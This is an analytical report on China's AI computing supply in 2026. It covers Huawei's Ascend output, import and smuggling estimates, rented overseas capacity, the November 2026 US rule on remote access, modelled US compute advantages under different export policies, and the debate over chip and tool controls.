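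In Huawei's larger networks, which connect thousands of chips, the chips can't all send data to one another at full speed at the same time. The 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can, at 0.9 terabytes per second each, and so can the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix, at 0.4 terabytes per second each. In a SuperPoD, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip must pass through links that many other chips share. Huawei doesn't publish how much data can cross the system at once, so it's hard to judge how serious the congestion is.

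This design suits some jobs. Many current models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The chips exchange frequent but tiny messages, so low bandwidth between them matters less. Nvidia's chips also lose bandwidth outside their rack, where each chip's data rate drops to about a ninth.

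Power is another cost. IFP puts CloudMatrix's performance per watt at 2.5 times below that of the best Blackwell servers.

### Software

Immature software reduces the computing power that Huawei's chips deliver in practice. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 80% according to its specifications. If every Ascend lost as much, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be equivalent to about 660,000, or just under 3% of Nvidia's output. The loss could be greater in training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

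Huawei can probably improve on this. Nvidia's software became so good partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and the shortage of Nvidia chips now pushes Chinese companies to do the same for Huawei. Huawei has released much of its software as open source. It also used scarce die area in the 950 to support the programming style that Nvidia's customers already use. But full software parity with Nvidia would only raise Huawei to its share on paper, which is under 4%.

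### Stacking logic dies

Huawei is relying on LogicFolding to make up for SMIC's older processes after 2030. This stacking design fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei says its first phone chip to use LogicFolding has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous chip. It also claims 41% lower power and a 13% higher top speed, but it measured these at different voltages, so a phone can't have both at once.

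Stacking two layers is much harder with a large AI chip. LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, so a factory can't pick out the good dies first, and both layers have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with 12% of stacks made from two 400 mm² dies and about 1% of those made from two 800 mm² dies. Cooling is also harder, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps 10.

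Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, which it considers equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chip in 2028, two years before Huawei's first folded Ascend chip. Two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class silicon would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre.

### Self-sufficiency forecasts

Several forecasts say that Chinese companies will soon supply most of China's AI chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) makes the strongest claim for 2026, that domestic chips are on track to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market. Bernstein published its forecast in *中国AI芯片大报告* ("big report on Chinese AI chips") and, according to Forkast, expects domestic capacity to exceed demand by 2028. GMT8 Press reports an unnamed bank's forecast for 2030,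 and Tom's Hardware attributes the same market size to Morgan Stanley. Goldman Sachs counts wafers instead of AI chips, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026).

| Forecaster | What it measures | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | China's high-end AI chip market | nearly 90% (2026) |
| Bernstein | China's AI chip market | 17% (2023), 55% (2027) |
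| Morgan Stanley, apparently (GMT8 Press) | China's AI chip needs | 76% (2030) |
| Goldman Sachs (Caixin) | Wafers at 7 nm and below | 8% (2025), 66% (2035) |

These are shares of the chips China buys, so they could be high even if China has few chips. If Chinese designers make 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and this is 90% of the domestic market, the whole market is under 1.5 million, about 4% of American production. DIGITIMES expects Huawei alone to take more than half of the Chinese market in 2026, but all Chinese vendors together to have only about 13% of the world market, with 2.1 million chips. DIGITIMES is probably counting chips, which would treat a 950PR the same as a Rubin, so even 13% probably overstates the Chinese vendors' share of compute.

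Domestic chips' share of a market can also rise because imports fall. In December 2025 TrendForce (2025) expected Chinese chips to take only about 50% of the Chinese market in 2026, with imports such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325 taking nearly 30%. By August it considered H200 shipments highly uncertain. If a country that buys 50 domestic chips and 50 foreign ones loses access to 44 of the foreign ones, its domestic share rises from 50% to 89% even though its factories make no more chips. TrendForce says in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* that the gap between China's demand for compute and its supply is still widening.

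The 90% is also hard to reconcile with IDC's count for the first half of 2026, in which Nvidia alone had about a third of the Chinese market. "High-end" may exclude many of the chips IDC counted, or TrendForce may expect Nvidia's sales to collapse in the second half. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reported IDC figures for 2025 in which Chinese companies accounted for nearly 41% of about 4 million cards.

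Bernstein forecasts that domestic output will more than double from $39 billion in 2027 to $91 billion in 2028, against demand of $88 billion, according to Aigazine, a secondary source. Bernstein thought supply might exceed demand by 2027 and put pressure on prices, but so far prices have risen. It also saw chip factories and packaging as the main bottlenecks in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI point to memory.

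The Chinese demand in these forecasts is small by American standards. IFP expected Nvidia to earn about $155 billion from data-centre computing in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026. Bernstein's forecast of demand for all of China in 2028 is $88 billion, or 57% of that. The bank's forecast of 76% self-sufficiency is for a market of only $67 billion in 2030, of which Chinese companies would supply about $51 billion.

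Chinese demand for AI chips is low partly because supply is low. McGuire says American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and he blames the chip shortage for most of the difference. If he is right, Chinese companies would buy far more chips once they could, so demand would rise with supply, and supply would take longer to meet it.

Some optimists expect supply to improve quickly. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* calls China's memory gap "one cycle, not one decade" and predicts that CXMT will ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and HBM4 in 2027. CXMT had not yet made HBM3E in volume by the autumn, so the 2026 date already looks too early.

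Goldman's forecast is lower, even with growth of 46% a year. Goldman expects China to produce 410,000 advanced wafers a month by 2035, against demand for 619,000, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. Working back from 2035 at that growth rate gives about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025, a fifth of SemiAnalysis's estimate, though Goldman may be subtracting wafers lost to poor yields. The same rate gives about 62,000 a month in 2030, barely enough for the low end of Epoch AI's 2030 case even if every wafer were used for Ascend chips.

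## How much computing power do Chinese firms get from abroad, and what do chip export rules change?

Chinese firms also get computing power by importing chips legally, buying smuggled ones and renting capacity in foreign data centres. In 2026 they legally imported very few Nvidia H200 chips. The capacity they rented may have been about as large as Huawei's entire output for the year.

| Source | 2026 estimate, in H100-equivalents | Basis |
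|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 1.3 million, including 880,000 from Huawei | Epoch AI's Huawei estimate, scaled up for other designers |
| Legal H200 imports | 730,000 forecast, few delivered | Grunewald's forecast, Kessler's later remark |
| Smuggled chips | under 180,000 to about 1 million | Grunewald (low), IFP (high) |
| Rented capacity abroad | about 1 million | One large cluster reported by SemiAnalysis |

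The rental figure can't meaningfully be added to the others, because it measures capacity available at one time and they measure capacity added during the year.

### A forecast for 2026

In early 2026 Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this to be legally imported H200s and about 25% to be Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei through proxies. He didn't count rented capacity, because the user doesn't own the chips.

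At IFP's conversion rate of 3.8 H100s per B300, his median is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Grunewald calculated that this would be enough to train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at the same time. The campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will alone hold about as much.

The forecast includes about 730,000 H200 chips, or 192,000 B300-equivalents, so it depends heavily on a trade that either the US or Chinese government could stop.

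### What happened to the H200

The H200 dates from 2024 and has the same logic die as the H100, with more and faster memory. IFP calculated that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. After President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in January, *Revision to License Review Policy* (2026), on how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips.

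Few H200s seem to have reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called H200 exports "minimal". Beijing reportedly withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping them.

IFP argued in October 2025 that China couldn't sustain its bans on weaker Nvidia chips while its own factories made so few, and in December that Chinese companies would still have strong reasons to buy the H200. The companies may well have wanted the chips, but IFP underestimated how long Beijing would hold out despite the shortage.

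Grunewald's H200 forecast was therefore wrong, though the 600,000 chips that Beijing reportedly held back would have brought the actual number close to it. Without H200s, his median forecast is 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of his interval.

His total may still turn out about right. He expected roughly 80,000 B300-equivalents from Ascends made in China, while Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output converts to about 230,000. Adding the 48,000 he expected from smuggling and illegal foreign production gives about 280,000, not far below his median. Much of the difference between the two Ascend estimates comes from the 950PR, for which Epoch AI relies on Huawei's own target. Without any 950PRs, the total would be about 180,000, still inside his interval.

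IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 is harder to reconcile with "minimal" H200 exports. The chips would amount to 678,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H200s, but only about 100,000 if they were all H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China. An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. Kessler's remark implies that few of the chips were H200s, but Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 in 2025, according to IFP. It is therefore unclear which chips were shipped and how much computing power they provide.

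### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling start from very little evidence. IFP's figure for 2026 rests on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. IFP extends it as follows:

- If the chips were all H100s, they were worth 37,000 B300-equivalents.
- American designers produced about 923,000 B300-equivalents in 2024, so smugglers took 4%.
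- If they took the same share of the 6.89 million expected in 2026, China would get 276,000.

This is more than a million H100-equivalents, over seven times as much as in 2024. The 4% assumption implies that smuggling grows as fast as the whole American chip industry. It would be equally reasonable to assume that the number of smuggled chips stays constant. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips again in 2026, the total would range from 37,000 B300-equivalents if every chip was an H100 to 140,000 if every chip was a B300.

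Grunewald's estimate of 48,000, which combines smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends, is near the bottom of that range. Nobody has published a count that would show which estimate is right.

Smuggling and renting can also involve the same companies. Singapore-based Megaspeed International provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

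### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import an Nvidia chip can pay to use one in another country. The October 2023 controls restricted exports to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, but didn't expressly mention selling those companies access to chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

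Southeast Asia became the main location for Chinese firms' computing abroad. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia was adding around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot of the new capacity.

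Electricity puts a rough upper limit on how many chips Chinese firms could use at these sites. By IFP's figures, a server with eight H200s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so 3 gigawatts could power about 2.4 million H200s before allowing for cooling. Chinese firms must be using far fewer, since the sites also serve American companies and run ordinary computing.

According to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Grunewald cites, ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, was due to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is about 950,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips.

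The Institute for Progress had projected that Chinese firms' overseas capacity would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If the ByteDance cluster is on schedule, it accounts for nearly all of the 2026 figure, and the projection is probably too low. If the cluster is late or ByteDance uses only part of it, the projection could be about right. Either way, Chinese firms were on course to rent about as much computing power as they acquired in the whole year.

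Rented chips have some advantages over owned Ascends. They run Nvidia's mature software and sit in the kind of large clusters that training needs. But the user can lose access if the law changes.

### The rule of November 2026

The law changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect, three days after its release. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an export control. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

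The central provision applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States. They need a licence if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies from certain countries. IFP uses total processing performance to compare chips, with speed counted in trillions of operations per second. "Aggregate" means the sum over all the chips.

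An H100 scores 15,832 on this measure, so the threshold of 12 million equals 758 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold to newer hardware, including 223 B300s, or four racks of 72. ByteDance's cluster would be more than a thousand times the threshold.

The other terms decide how hard the limit is to avoid:

- Companies covered. The limit applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered.
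- Linked sites. BIS adds together data centres that share resources or workloads, even if they are connected only by a network. Splitting one cluster among several buildings wouldn't help.
- Knowledge. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.
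- Work for others. A licence is also needed when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for the covered companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- Recommender systems. The licence requirement exempts commercial systems that choose products or posts for users. Operators must report their use of the exemption to BIS, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains.

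The recommender exemption could matter a lot for a company like ByteDance, which has a plausible commercial use for many chips. Chips that rank videos can often train language models too, so enforcing the exemption means checking what the operator runs on them.

The rule applies to chips already installed abroad. A data centre needs a licence to start using them for covered companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule could therefore do little to reduce the compute that Chinese firms rented during 2026.

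BIS will decide applications case by case, so this isn't an outright ban either. National Law Review notes that the text doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported. A Chinese developer could in principle move its work from Malaysia to Texas.

### Smuggling routes and foreign factories

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the chips' suppliers must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS added a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

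BIS also made it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. If BIS hasn't approved or authorised a chip's designer, factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are subject to control, and the rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This addresses the route that Huawei used in 2024, when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo. The rule also affects designers in friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those in Israel that don't already have approval.

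Finally, BIS formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but nobody enforced. The rule would have let a customer receive shipments totalling 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the new threshold applies to access rather than shipments.

### Will the rental limits hold?

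One doubt is whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. BIS says its 2023 controls already prohibited some of these rentals, a position that National Law Review treats with open disbelief. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A company challenging the rule could cite both that support and BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export.

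Enforcement also depends on other countries. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records would help inspectors find missing chips but wouldn't show who was using the remaining ones.

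By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks. BIS was accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the deadline for existing rentals was more than two months away. The rule's effect will probably depend on how many licences BIS grants to large Chinese customers.

### What if the United States sold more chips?

An October 2025 IFP study modelled how exports of Nvidia's B30A chip would affect how much new compute each country obtains in 2026. Nvidia was reportedly designing the B30A for China, with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price.

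A cluster of half-speed B30A chips would cost Chinese developers about 24% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, based on IFP's estimates. It would need twice the networking, about 1.1 times the server spending and 0.8 times the energy. Servers account for 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. IFP rounds the increase to 20% and thinks the Chinese government could easily cover it.

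All nine of its scenarios follow from a simple calculation:

US advantage = 0.75 × (A − kX) ÷ (C + X)

A is American output (6.89 million B300-equivalents), C is Chinese output (167,000), and X is the American compute that reaches China. The United States gets 75% of the rest and its partners get 25%. k is 0 if chipmakers can produce extra chips for China, and 1 if every chip for China means one fewer for other customers.

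| Scenario | American compute reaching China, B300-equivalents | Advantage if supply can expand | Advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 0 | 31x | 31x |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.1 million | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.0 million | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| China buys 45% of all American designers' planned output | 3.1 million | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

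The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% assumes that Chinese firms would stockpile AI chips as they stockpiled chipmaking tools in 2024, when several foreign toolmakers got well over 40% of their revenue from China. (For the last case with expandable supply, IFP's text gives 31% of planned output, but its 1.6x only follows from 45%. The 31% is China's share of the resulting sales.)

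China ends up ahead only if every American designer sells freely, China buys nearly half of all the chips, and the factories can't increase production. This is very unlikely, because Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips rather than sell them, and IFP calls the case extreme. The 4.0x and 3.3x cases are easier to imagine, and they would already remove most of the American advantage.

The first chips China gets from abroad reduce the American advantage in computing power the most, because China's own output is so small. In IFP's model, 276,000 smuggled B300-equivalents cut that advantage by almost two-thirds, though they amount to only 4% of American output.

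Trump decided in November 2025 not to sell Blackwell chips to China, and IFP's December study turned to the H200 and its sibling the H100, both from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The study changed three assumptions:

- Chinese buyers would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios, but get only 70% as much compute for the money. They would also receive smaller subsidies, of at most $15 billion.
- Smuggling of Blackwells would continue, since Hopper sales wouldn't satisfy the demand for better chips.
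- The results depend on number format, because Hoppers can't do the 4-bit arithmetic at which Blackwells are fastest.

Unrestricted H200 sales reduce the American advantage from 21x to between 4.0x and 1.3x at 8 bits, or from 49x to between 6.7x and 2.1x with full use of 4 bits. (IFP's summary gives 1.2x rather than 1.3x.) At 8 bits, H200 sales therefore reduce the American lead nearly as much as B30A sales do.

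IFP finds that for many uses that involve running models, the H200, a Hopper chip, delivers nearly the same performance per dollar as Blackwell chips, because it offers similar memory bandwidth for the money. But for large mixture-of-experts models that must answer quickly, industry experts told IFP that the H200 would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as Blackwell chips for the same work.

### Updating the ratios

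IFP's figure for Chinese output predates the 950PR. Later totals based on Epoch AI's numbers are 36.5 million H100-equivalents for American designers and 1.3 million for Chinese ones. With these totals, IFP's formula gives an American advantage of 21x with no exports or smuggling, down from 31x. With smuggling, the advantage falls to about 18x at Grunewald's level and 10x at IFP's.

If Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s, the advantage would have dropped from 21x to about 14x, ignoring smuggling. The drop is much larger in IFP's Hopper scenarios because China buys about three times as much compute in even the lowest of them.

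The B30A results barely change with the newer output figures, because China would buy so many American chips that its own production would hardly affect the total.

IFP's ratios also leave out rentals. Counting ByteDance's cluster as Chinese would reduce the current advantage from 10x–18x to about 7x–11x, assuming all its chips were made in 2026. If BIS refused licences for such clusters, the advantage would regain most of that loss over time, unless the Chinese customers found other chips to rent.

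The table compares the policy options but leaves out rented capacity. Its last two rows assume that Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips, which it mostly didn't in 2026.

| Policy | Assumptions | US advantage in new 2026 compute | With newer output estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | No exports, no smuggling | 31x (21x at 8 bits, 49x at 4 bits) | 21x | IFP, October 2025; IFP, December 2025 |
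| Current | Negligible legal exports, some smuggling | 11.2x–11.7x | 10x–18x | IFP, October 2025 |
| Hopper sales | H200s without quantity limits | 4.0x–1.3x at 8 bits, 6.7x–2.1x at 4 bits | Little changed | IFP, December 2025 |
| Blackwell-class sales | B30As from Nvidia, or chips from all American designers | 4.0x–1.7x from Nvidia alone; from all designers, 1.6x to a Chinese lead of 1.1x | Little changed | IFP, October 2025 |

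## Do export controls slow Chinese chipmaking or spur it?

Export rules also affect how many chips China makes for itself, and the effect depends on what the United States withholds. A ban on finished chips such as the H200 could help China's chip industry, because it gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. But Huawei and its suppliers can't make as many chips without foreign tools, parts and memory, so a ban on those holds the industry back.

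### The case against chip bans

The best-known critic of chip bans is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In *‘I take full responsibility’*, his prepared remarks for a private meeting with lawmakers on 1 December 2026, he argued that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei a "protected home market" in which to build scale and develop rival standards. He said the United States had made the same mistake with 5G phone networks.

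A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's immature software. If it can't buy them, it orders from Huawei. Those orders pay for new designs, larger production runs help SMIC find and fix defects, and the cloud company's engineers report bugs. Huawei's next chip is better as a result, and the customer may stay even if Washington later allows Nvidia to sell to it again.

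A ban can help Huawei even if it can't supply more chips, because buyers without an alternative will pay more. If Huawei sold the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 and charged 60% more than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed, it would take in almost $4 billion more. Some of that would go toward more expensive memory.

Huang also argues that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, saying Nvidia wants to "hook" China, which would give the United States power over China.

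Some Chinese analysts expect the same substitution. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Another analyst said Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running existing models, which is what the H200 does best.

Huang doesn't argue for unrestricted sales. In his 3 December testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had lobbied in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority.

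### The case for them

The main reply is that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. IFP argues that American chips would therefore add to China's supply without replacing any domestic production. It also expects that, whatever Washington does, Beijing will keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and it doubts that H200 sales would have made SMIC scale back.

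Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar argument about dependence. He wrote in January 2026 that China would develop its own chips "one way or another", but that this would take many years and American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, was blunter, telling a House committee that nobody in 1962 would have sold rockets to Moscow to get it "addicted" to American space technology (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026).

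Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

Beijing's actions in 2026 give the reply some support. Nvidia said in an August regulatory filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200s that Washington had licensed. If Beijing keeps Nvidia out, Huawei has a protected home market even without an American ban. The restrictions also suggest that Beijing is trying to avoid the dependence that Huang presents as an American advantage.

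The restriction is also a problem for the other side's argument. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing restricted that too. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but it now seems at least as likely that it really prefers domestic ones. And imports can add to China's supply only if Beijing allows them.

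China's dependence on imported chips can give the United States leverage, at least for a time. The 2024 cutoff of high-bandwidth memory hurt Chinese chip designers, but only after they had used up their stockpile. Chinese companies that depended on Nvidia would probably stockpile chips at the first sign of a ban, so the United States could use this leverage only once, and only after selling China many chips.

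The reply is also stronger for the next year or two than for later years. A factory planned today will make its first chips in a few years, and its investors care about demand then. Bernstein expects Chinese supply to exceed demand by 2028. If that is right, American chips would start to take sales from Huawei at about that time, and fear of this could discourage investment sooner. If the shortage lasts into the 2030s, Huang's argument is much weaker.

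### What would settle the argument?

The two sides make different predictions about what happens after Washington loosens or tightens a chip rule.

| Measure | If American chips replace Huawei's | If they add to supply | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's orders | Fall when imports resume | Stay above what it can make | Huawei said supply couldn't keep up |
| Ascend prices | Fall when imports resume | Change little | 950PR up about 20%, 950DT up 60% |
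| SMIC's utilisation | Drops after a few months | Stays nearly full | Rose from 93.7% to 97.3% |
| Investment in factories | Companies cut or delay plans | Companies continue | SMIC and CXMT still expanding |

The evidence from 2026 favours IFP's view, but it isn't a clean test. Few H200s reached China, so Huawei faced little extra competition. A worldwide memory shortage also pushed up prices, and SMIC's utilisation figure covers much more than AI chips.

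Long-run investment is even harder to interpret. China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025, according to Alperovitch. Growth averaged about 19% a year and began well before the first broad chip ban in 2022. To show that the ban spurred investment, an analyst would have to find that spending rose above its earlier trend and that stockpiling ahead of tool controls doesn't fully explain the rise.

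The limits on rented computing power, which took effect in November 2026, may be a better test. If they force ByteDance to replace a cluster as powerful as Huawei's annual output, demand for Ascends will jump without any change in what SMIC can buy. If Huang is right, Chinese companies will respond during 2027 with larger advance orders and new factory plans. If the only result is a higher price for Ascends, the limits will have reduced China's computing power without doing much to build its industry.

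### From tools to chips

Tool controls work through the number of wafers a factory can process and the share of dies that work. For lithography, a rough formula is:

wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a DUV machine can make 120,000 exposures a month and a 7 nm-class wafer needs 40. One machine then supports 3,000 wafers a month, and SMIC would need about 27 machines to make the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027. Real figures vary by machine and process, but even if each machine supported only a third as many wafers, SMIC would need about 80 machines.

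Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Most presumably make older chips, and some may be too imprecise for 7 nm work. But AI chips seem to need only a modest share of the machines, which limits how much a ban on new ones can slow their production.

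The ban on EUV machines has had a clearer effect. McGuire attributes SMIC's failure to get past 7 nm to equipment controls, and points out that Nvidia's last 7 nm AI chip came out in 2020. David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. According to the same article, the yield from using older machines for advanced chips is about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working dies, and each wafer also needs extra exposures.

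Multi-patterning also needs more etching, which removes material from a wafer, and more deposition, which adds a thin film to it. Memory makers depend on the tools for these steps too. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* reports that CXMT has been mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM since September 2026 with DUV machines and repeated exposures. CXMT also needs specialised etching, thinning and bonding machines to turn DRAM into high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of any of these would limit how many 950DTs Huawei can make.

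### Gaps in the tool controls

Analysts and lawmakers point to several ways in which Chinese factories still get foreign equipment and help:

- Older DUV machines. The Dutch have kept EUV machines from China since 2019 and top-end DUV machines since 2023, but ASML can still sell many of the rest.
- Servicing. American toolmakers can't maintain equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*
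- Moving tools between factories. A company can buy a machine for an older production line and later use it on an advanced one, a concern that lawmakers raise in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).
- New companies. US officials assess the subsidiaries and affiliates of restricted firms one by one, so a new company can buy equipment until they get to it, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes.

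Chinese buyers have used these gaps, going from about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Alperovitch adds that the American share of China's equipment imports fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025, which is why he wants allies to adopt the same rules. But his figures also imply that the dollar value of imports from the United States rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion.

### China's own toolmakers

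Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly under the controls. Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. At that pace their share would reach half in the early to mid-2030s, though a wider ban on foreign tools would force factories to buy local ones sooner.

Progress varies a lot by type of tool. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition equipment to be at or near the level advanced chips require, although the machines may be slower and their makers couldn't quickly replace all the foreign ones. Lithography is much further behind. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that anyone was producing chips with the SSA/800-10W, a DUV scanner from the Chinese company SMEE.

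China makes about five DUV machines a year, according to VietTimes. Chinese factories have added at least 170 since the end of 2023, or more than 50 a year, and nearly all of them are foreign. Five machines a year would do little for the wider chip industry, but they could matter for AI. If they worked as well as ASML's, each year's five machines would add capacity for 15,000 advanced wafers a month in the earlier example, which is close to Nikkei's estimate of China's current advanced output.

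Chinese EUV machines seem further off. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert quoted by Global Times in late November 2026, said the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck. A working Chinese EUV machine would help SMIC more than additional DUV machines would.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to try to close these gaps. It would ban sales to anyone in China of DUV immersion machines, the type SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips. It would also restrict equipment, parts and servicing for all factories and affiliates of five companies: SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC.

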